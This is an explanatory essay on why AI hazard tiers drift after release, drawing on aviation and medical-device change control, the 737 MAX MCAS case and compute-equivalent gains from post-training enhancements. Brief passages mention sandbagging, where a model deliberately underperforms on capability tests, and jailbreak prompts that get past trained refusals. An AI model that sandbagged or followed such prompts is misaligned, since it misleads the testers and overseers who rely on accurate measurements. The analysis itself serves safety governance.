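# How an AI model's hazard tier can change after release

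## Hazard tiers and why they assume a fixed function

A hazard tier is a category that a developer or regulator assigns to an AI model according to the harm the model could enable. The tier determines how much testing the model must have and which safeguards it needs: trained refusals, output filters, limits on who may use it, and security for its weights, the numbers set by training that govern how it behaves. Developers usually set the tier before release, based on tests. People may later learn to get more out of the model even if its weights don't change, so the tier can become too low for what the model now makes possible.

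Suppose a developer tests a chatbot that can only read and write text, finds that it gives a would-be hacker little help, and puts it in a low tier. Four months after release, the developer connects the model to the web and lets it run code. It can now look up a newly published software flaw, write a program to exploit it, run the program, read the error message and try again. Nobody has retrained the model or tested it doing any of this. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government's first year of testing advanced models, lists new tools such as web search among the changes after release that could justify testing a model again.

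Hazard grades are much older than AI. In machinery and aviation, unlike in AI, a grade applies to a particular job that a piece of equipment does. This difference explains much of why AI tiers go out of date.

### Grades for a defined job

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep people safe, such as railway signals, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It covers safety functions, which are specific things that equipment must do to control a specific hazard. The publisher's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Cleaners lift the cover, so the blade has to stop before a hand can reach it. The hazard analysis therefore requires that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within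 one second. A risk assessment then determines how certain that outcome has to be, based on the injury (an amputation or a bruise) and how often anyone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). For this machine, the result is safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2.

There are four such levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each corresponds to a band of failure probabilities, which Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* sets out as follows.

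| Level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed (rare use) | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Use counts as rare if it happens at most once a year and at most twice as often as engineers check the equipment for hidden faults. Each step up the scale cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. If someone lifts the blade cover every day, the right-hand column applies. SIL 2 then means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly one in 114 years of continuous running.

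A SIL is a property of a safety function, not of a system or its parts, according to Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reproduces IEC's own text. In the blade example, the function includes the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake, working together in a particular environment. If the same switch were fitted to a machine whose blade takes three seconds to stop, the function would fail even though every component worked. The standard also doesn't specify which level a given application needs, as Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* explains. Someone has to work that out for each use, and the result affects how rigorously engineers must meet the standard's other requirements.

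Aviation has a similar system for software. DO-178C, the main standard for programs that run on aircraft, has five levels, A to E, based on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines as causing multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and E covers failures with no effect on safety. Under the same guidance, a catastrophic failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and a hazardous one on the order of one in ten million.

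These figures apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and a software level has no failure rate of its own. The regulator reasons that nobody can exhaustively test a complex, integrated system, so a rigorous development process has to make up for the missing tests. DO-178C therefore sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

Aviation software is also graded by its use. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) ties the minimum software level to the severity of failures "for a given function". An engineer who wants to reuse old software in a new installation must compare the level it was built to with the level required there. A program good enough for one aircraft system may therefore not meet the level required for another, even if its code is unchanged. If the code changes, the engineer also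 carries out a change impact analysis to identify which safety findings are affected and which must be redone.

### What an AI tier grades

AI hazard tiers also use graded rigour, but they apply it to something much less definite. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6-Sol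 as High. Each judgement applies to the model as a whole, regardless of how a particular customer uses it.

Other developers have comparable schemes. Anthropic's first policy called the protections required at each level of capability "AI Safety Levels", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their models are safe, calls such levels a potential analogue of SILs, but notes that engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

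SILs and hazard tiers both tell people how much care to take, but they grade different dangers. A SIL concerns the danger that a protective device will fail, and engineers can estimate how often an interlock fails from its parts and working conditions. With a hazard tier, the danger is that someone could succeed in using a model to cause harm, which depends heavily on who is trying, with what equipment and for how long.

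Under IEC 61508, when equipment has several safety functions, the strictest level among them applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. AI developers do something similar when they grade a model on a few categories of severe harm and choose safeguards based on the worst result. However, the engineer starts from a finished list of functions, while users of a general-purpose model keep adding to the list after release.

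Some developers' tiers already allow for equipment. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", and its biological counterpart includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. This is a strength, but testers still have to choose particular tools on a particular date, so their results are little evidence of what the model could do with next year's tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to account for the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The reviewers gave that developer 25% for its explanation of how later enhancements enter its assessments.

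Regulators face the same difficulty. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) covers models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". Yet the European Commission accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risk because of its reach or the scaffolding around it.

AI hazard tiers therefore implicitly assume a fixed function. Developers know that their models have many uses, but when they assign a tier, they assume that the means available to testers will remain representative of those available to everyone else.

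### Effective capability and how it rises

Effective capability is the best result users can get from a model with any combination of the prompts, tools, software, computing budget and fine-tuning available to them. A new option can therefore raise a fixed model's effective capability but cannot lower it, since users can ignore options that make results worse. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability. A test measures only what one group of people elicited with one set of these resources.

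Prompting is the easiest way to make a released model more capable. A user can give it better instructions or relevant documents, or have it reason step by step before it answers. Settings also matter, such as temperature, which controls how predictable the output is.

Scaffolding takes more work to build. It is software around a model, and it plans steps, calls tools, stores results and feeds them back. AI can now do some of the building, so someone with no talent for writing agent software can delegate the job. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model builds the scaffolding for another. The builder gets a random 2% sample of the test questions, tries out a design, studies the failures and revises. Its grade depends mainly on the other model's average score across four benchmarks.

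Tool access gives a model new affordances, meaning things it has the means to do, such as browsing the web, running code or spending money. Scaffolding often comes with tools, but the two can vary separately. To research something online, for example, a model needs a browser to look things up, but it may still get lost without a plan.

More computing per task can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single try would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The extra tries also help only if the user can recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking because the user can see whether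 the break-in worked.

Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, by training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Researchers call all of these methods post-training enhancements.

The gains are not automatic. *DCAS* (2026) compared four strong open models with about 30 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for programming, on a benchmark of real software bugs, and ran every model in four scaffolds. Each fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that it had not trained with, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more across scaffolds than those of the original models. Two of the models at first failed completely in one scaffold because of a mismatch over how much text they could take in at once, so their scores there reflected a configuration problem until someone found a workaround. A tester who uses only one scaffold may therefore get a poor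 result, conclude that the model is weak, and place it in too low a hazard tier, while an attacker can try several scaffolds to find one that suits the model.

### Four reasons a tier can be wrong

Many rules call for new tests when someone modifies a model. Such a rule reliably catches only one of the four things that can make a tier wrong, and only if whoever makes the change reports it.

The first test may have underestimated the model, for example if testers tried each problem once and a user later tries the same problem fifty times. Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2024 review which found that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps. Time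 pressure makes these gaps likely. The AI Security Institute can complete its quickest automated tests within a few days, but with low confidence that they reach the most advanced abilities, and its deepest assessments can take several weeks. Even with all its methods, the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Where testers cannot overcome it, OpenAI proposes assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will instead overestimate the model. In all these cases, the tier was wrong on the day of release, and nobody has modified anything. This is therefore not tier drift, the growing mismatch between a model's assigned tier and the one it now warrants, though it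 may look like drift when the error is discovered.

The system around the model may also have changed, as when the chatbot gained a browser. A rule about modifications to the model's weights will miss this kind of change, but a rule about modifications to the product may catch it. Neither rule is likely to help when an outsider publishes a better agent framework and thousands of people plug the old model into it, because the developer has released nothing new. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) raises a parallel problem about whether models behave as intended. Its pilot experiment kept three models fixed and ran the same 15 prompts under four sets of surrounding instructions. This is also a sensible way to measure how much of a change in capability comes from the system around the model.

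The model's weights may also change. A security firm might fine-tune a general model on thousands of write-ups of past break-ins and make it much better at hacking. Rules about modifications are meant for this case, and the developer can see the fine-tuning when it runs through the developer's own service. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, the firm may fine-tune it on its own machines and tell nobody. The rule still formally applies, but the original developer has no way of knowing about the change.

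Finally, the safeguards or the outside world may change while the model's ability stays the same, and a rule about modifications does not cover these changes. If someone posts a prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals, anyone can copy it to get help that only skilled attackers could extract before. If a supplier starts selling cheap automated laboratory equipment, amateurs can skip a manual step that used to defeat most of them. The risk can also fall, for instance when software makers repair the flaws that a model was good at exploiting.

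A tier's definition may also miss some changes in a model's hazard. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline lets OpenAI compare models with each other, but the danger a model adds depends on what else people can get today.

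## How aviation and medicine control changes after approval

Safety engineers expect their products to change, for example when a supplier stops making a sensor, a customer wants a faster machine, or a test reveals a fault. Repeating the entire safety assessment after every change would be slow and expensive, but repeating none of it would leave the approval based on an outdated version of the product. Engineers usually use change impact analysis to identify which findings a change could invalidate, and redo only those.

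### Change impact analysis, step by step

IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the standards for safety equipment and aircraft software, both require this analysis, which amounts to four steps. The machine with the rotating blade, which must stop within one second after a cleaner lifts the cover, can illustrate them. Suppose the manufacturer wants to fit a heavier blade that can cut thicker material.

The engineer first describes the change. IEC 61508 calls for a written request that gives the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. When the change repairs a fault, the safety equipment certifier exida advises engineers in *So What's an Impact Analysis?* to keep asking why the fault happened until they reach its root cause.

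Next, the engineer traces what the change affects. With the same braking force, a blade's stopping time is proportional to its rotational inertia, or resistance to a change in spin. If the old blade took 0.8 seconds to stop, a new one with 50% more inertia will take 1.2 seconds. The machine now fails its safety requirement, although the brake, switch and software are unchanged. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* also advises plant engineers to check how a change to one safety function affects the others and the amount of risk reduction each layer of protection must supply. In software, engineers follow the flow of data and control through the program and check its timing, memory use and operating values such as limits. Under DO-178C, they must also consider how components depend on one another, because code well beyond the changed lines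 may need checking again.

The engineer then rechecks the hazard classification. The blade's interlock originally needed safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2). If thicker material clogs the machine and cleaners have to open it more often, the interlock may now need a higher level. Under DO-178C, developers similarly review the aircraft's safety assessment in light of the change. If the required software level has risen, they have to bring their old evidence up to the new standard. In both cases, the review has to come before any retesting because the classification determines how much testing is enough.

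Finally, the team repeats the affected checks. Under IEC 61508, engineers return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and work forward from there. How much they repeat depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). The standard highly recommends rechecking the changed software module at all four levels. It recommends rechecking other affected modules at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upwards. Assessors using a template from the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, look for a record of every modification, with its approval and a justification that refers to the impact analysis.

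Software can need a change impact analysis even if nobody has edited it. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) links this analysis to three sections of DO-178C, which cover modified software, software moved to a different aircraft installation, and changes in the application or the development environment. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a developer who wants to keep using an older approved process must show that neither the process nor the development environment has changed significantly. Putting an AI model into new scaffolding is similar to installing old flight software in a new aircraft.

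A weakness of this method is that the people who want to make a change usually also describe it and judge how far its effects reach. If they think the change is minor, they will trace few of its effects and repeat little of the earlier work. Boeing's handling of one flight-control function on the 737 MAX shows how much damage such a judgement can do.

### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines. During early design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle-of-attack reading from a sensor was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small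 adjustable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

MCAS originally activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would rarely experience. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign. The *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee, whose majority staff investigated the aircraft, compares the two versions.

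| | Original design | Design after March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Flight conditions | High G-force manoeuvres | Also ordinary, unaccelerated flight |

The maximum stabilizer movement per activation had more than quadrupled. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation would last just over nine seconds instead of about two. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The stabilizer's full nose-down range was slightly less than 5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it all the way, according to Dominic Gates's March 2019 investigation in *The Seattle Times*.

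The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, a year after the redesign, so the safety assessment of MCAS was already out of date at approval. The system had changed before approval, not in service. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that tests an early version of a system, gives it better tools before launch and releases it in the tier assigned to the early version. A rule that required new tests only for changes after release would not cover either case.

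On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

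### The hazard class and its assumptions

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, meaning that an activation might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. The next class up, "hazardous", covers serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people. *The Seattle Times* reported that Boeing used this class for an activation during an extreme manoeuvre, a banked descending spiral.

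The class determined how unlikely a failure had to be. A "major" failure had to have a probability below one in 100,000, which a single sensor could usually meet. A "hazardous" one had to be below one in 10 million, which typically required two separate inputs. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, as quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, adds that the "major" rating exempted Boeing from two more rigorous analyses. One traces the effects of each possible component failure, and the other works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. These analyses might have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on one sensor at a time.

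Even the "hazardous" rating did not lead Boeing to add a second sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains part of the reason in its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 was enough to reach the required one in 10 million. JATR objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not standard for showing that a system met the safety rule.

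All of these ratings depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, correct it at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it kept moving. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them on all its models. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing cited this result repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

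The simulator test took place more than three years before the redesign, so the hazard class was questionable from the start. The redesign then made the hazard worse. An AI model's hazard tier can likewise be too low from the start and then become outdated.

### What Boeing checked again

JATR found that Revision C of Boeing's requirements for the software contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later versions. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added the low-speed values.

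However, according to a footnote in the NTSB report, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class should stay the same. This is compatible with JATR's finding, since a simulator session does not necessarily lead to a revised safety document. The accounts differ more on what the simulator tests covered. Boeing told the NTSB that they included an unwanted activation up to MCAS's maximum authority. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations. In either case, Boeing reviewed the classification without fully tracing what the change affected.

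The simulator tests also left out the cause of the failure. Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have and watched how the pilots responded. In a real aircraft, the bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots therefore had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure.

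Boeing also reasoned that several MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. This was true only if the crew fully corrected every activation. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots countered most of the activations but didn't fully counter the last few. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, a Boeing engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think it was a safety issue, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

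Boeing's practice of studying the worst case left another gap. Its analysis of multiple angle-of-attack failures considered one scenario, in which the sensor on one side failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated this scenario as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a much simpler failure, false readings from one sensor, far more dangerous. Assessing only the worst scenario can miss a change that makes a more likely one nearly as bad.

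Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used it. The tanker's version took data from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the control column. The version that went into service on the 737 MAX had none of these safeguards.

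### What reached the regulator

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted documents to the FAA detailing the change, according to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) in the *Los Angeles Times*. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Several FAA engineers told *The Seattle Times* that they had seen only the 0.6-degree limit, and that the 2.5-degree figure was new to them when Boeing gave it to airlines after the Lion Air crash.

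Boeing disputes that it hid the redesign. It told the House committee that it had repeatedly shared the expanded operating range with the FAA and foreign regulators, and that FAA personnel had watched the new version during flight tests. JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other required documents to describe the move to low speeds. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have shown the new MCAS to a test pilot without telling the engineer who was relying on the old description to judge its hazards.

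The flight tests may not have been conclusive either. Boeing was still updating the software in late 2016, so some tests of the control systems used the older, less powerful version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS and worried that if they emphasised its novelty, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed. On the day Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether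 the pilot knew about it.

The FAA also had few people to catch the omission. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 employees in its certification unit. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but delegated their approval in the last few months before certification.

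The rules were partly at fault. Because the MAX was a modified version of an approved aircraft, the FAA used its Changed Product Rule, which requires a manufacturer to reassess only the parts that a change affects. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It found the process effective for self-contained changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects and for interactions between systems. The rule also depends on what the manufacturer chooses to highlight. In 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA had paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

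After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of their own oversight. They found gaps in the information Boeing had given them, but no "noncompliances". The committee treats this as evidence of a serious gap in the regulations. That seems right, because rules that controlled change well would not let a company quadruple the power of a flight-control function without revising its safety assessment.

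Engineers eventually fixed the design. The FAA's review before the aircraft returned to service lists MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabilizer as the first three safety issues. Anyone doing a proper impact analysis in 2016 would have had good reason to examine all three.

### The FDA's plans for changes to AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical devices whose makers intend to keep changing them. A company that sells software for reading scans may want to retrain it whenever hospitals supply more data. If every update needed a new review, patients might depend for months on a version that the company already knew how to improve.

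Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, explains how to apply this test. If a change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the software to its last cleared specification, the manufacturer can document it without a new submission. Any other change generally needs a new 510(k) if it could introduce or alter a risk of significant harm, requires new protection against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

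For medical devices, the manufacturer analyzes the impact of each change, and a rule determines when to involve the regulator. This suits occasional updates, but manufacturers usually retrain an AI device to change its clinical performance, so many useful updates would need a submission to the regulator.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The device must be safe and effective without these changes. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as the plan intended.

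The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. An example from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which first set out the approach, helps explain them. The device is software that monitors intensive care patients and raises an alarm when their heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels suggest they are becoming unstable.

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer plans to make. For the monitor, the manufacturer might list retraining the software on new patient data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

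For each change, the modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the software, and deliver the update to users. It also sets the standard the new version must meet. Because the manufacturer sets this standard before it sees the results, it cannot lower it to let a disappointing update through. If a new version fails, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

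The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It must consider the changes both individually and together. For example, two updates to the monitor might each be harmless but together make it less reliable for one group of patients. JATR criticised aviation's Changed Product Rule for handling such cumulative effects badly.

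The FDA was already using the approach before Congress wrote it into law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and checking in real time whether the image is good enough. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used it to take standard heart images, and five cardiologists then assessed their quality. The authorisation included a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA highlighted in its 2021 action plan for AI devices. Later versions under such a plan may guide users better, but they keep the same function of helping someone get usable images of a heart.

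A plan does not cover every change a manufacturer might want to make. Suppose retraining enables the intensive care monitor to predict instability 15 minutes before it happens. That may be a valuable improvement, but the original plan did not include it, and doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm about something already under way. The discussion paper makes a similar distinction for an app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions. The manufacturer could plan to support more smartphone cameras that meet set specifications, but offering the app directly to patients would need another review because a patient may not recognise a bad result. The manufacturer follows the ordinary rules for a change outside the plan, and generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself.

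Boeing would have found it hard to expand MCAS unnoticed under a system like this. It would have had to state in advance how far the stabilizer limit might rise and at what speeds MCAS might operate. A plan for a high-speed function with a 0.6-degree limit would not have covered a function that also worked at low speed and moved the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. The FAA would still have depended on Boeing to report the change honestly, but Boeing could less easily have treated it as a detail. This doesn't settle whether developers could use pre-approved changes for AI models, because a general-purpose model differs from a medical device in what people use it for and who can change it.

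### A known function and a known manufacturer

Both regimes rely on the regulator knowing what the product is for. Engineers could have traced the effects of the MCAS redesign because MCAS had one job and a limited set of inputs. The FDA can say that a 15-minute prediction falls outside the monitor's plan because the plan starts from an intended use. When a customer connects a general-purpose AI model to new tools, the developer may have no earlier assessment of that use.

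Both systems also rely on the manufacturer making every change, or on anyone else who makes one taking on similar duties. No airline could rewrite MCAS itself. An outside company that wants to modify an aircraft must apply for its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate. This process can still leave gaps. JATR could not determine whether an optional head-up display, which another company had got approved for the MAX, showed all the warnings pilots needed when sensors disagreed. In medicine, a company that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use counts as a remanufacturer and takes on a manufacturer's obligations.

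Outsiders may not need anyone's approval to build new scaffolding for an AI model or fine-tune an open-weight one, and the developer may have no description of the change from which to start an impact analysis.

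## Measuring capability gains without retraining

Improvements to an AI model have no natural unit, unlike Boeing's expansion of MCAS, which anyone with both designs could have measured in degrees of stabilizer movement. If one technique adds ten points to a model's mathematics score and another helps it answer questions about recent events, it is hard to say which gain is larger.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured each improvement in a common unit, the extra training compute (arithmetic done during training) that would have raised the score by the same amount. Models tend to get better at many tasks as developers use more training compute, so compute is a rough proxy for general ability.

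### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation starts with a model that took an amount of compute *C* to train. A researcher applies a post-training enhancement, such as a better prompt or a new tool, and measures the new score. The researcher then estimates *C*′, the compute it would take to train an unenhanced model of the same family to that score. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

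gain = *C*′ / *C*

Suppose a model took 10²⁵ operations to train and, once enhanced, performs as well as an unenhanced model that took 5 × 10²⁵. The gain is then 5. An enhancement that makes no difference has a gain of 1.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation did not improve significantly, so the gain there was about 1.

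The study sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives the one-time compute as a share of the compute for pre-training (the main training run), and the running compute as a multiple of the original.

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 on two mathematics tests | None | 10 |
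| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data generation | A model writes coding puzzles, solves them and trains on the correct solutions | About 22 or more on a programming test | 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in a summary with the same title. It puts the one-time cost below 10% of the pre-training cost in every case, and often below 0.1%. The study estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 0.1% would be $50,000, which many small organisations could afford.

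These figures leave out labour. One method for checking mathematical solutions needed only about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but people also had to judge 800,000 steps of reasoning. At five seconds each, that would take more than 1,000 hours.

Most enhancements added nothing to the running cost, but Epoch AI reports increases of up to about 100 times, and the paper's own table lists one of 200 times. Such an increase might ruin a company that answers millions of questions a day. It would be much less of an obstacle to someone who needs one dangerous answer, because a single query normally costs so little.

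### Why the figures are rough

Gains depend on the task. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, the gain was more than 3,900 as measured by people's ratings of its answers, but there was no gain on many standard language tests. The authors consider the first figure too optimistic because the fine-tuning directly targeted such ratings. Gains also depend on the model. Step-by-step prompting had a gain of about 9 with Google's PaLM models, but this estimate was inflated because the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size. The authors found smaller gains with newer models.

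Some estimates also rely on extrapolated scaling curves. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on one question-answering test, and the researchers assumed that it took ten times as much compute to train. The LATS agent scored 39 points higher than an older agent design. If every 15 points requires ten times more compute, a 39-point improvement is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The researchers drew this line through only two data points and call the result very uncertain. The same kind of extrapolation gave a factor of 1.2 million for one mathematics model.

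The combined gain from several enhancements is not necessarily the product of their individual gains. Two enhancements with gains of 5 would give 25 only if their effects did not overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Results can also be irregular. In one of their examples, the developers of AlphaCode, a programming model, added six techniques one after another. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score.

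For hazard tiers, the most serious limit of compute-equivalent gain is that it cannot be calculated when an enhancement makes a new kind of task possible. The study describes an agent built on GPT-4 that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. Without access to the robot, a model could not run those experiments however much training it had, so there is no *C*′ to calculate.

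### Forecasting later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin, so that protections apply before a model's measured ability reaches the dangerous level. To set the size of this margin, a developer needs to know how much ability enhancements are likely to add while the model remains in use. This matters most for an open-weight or stolen model, which the developer can't take back.

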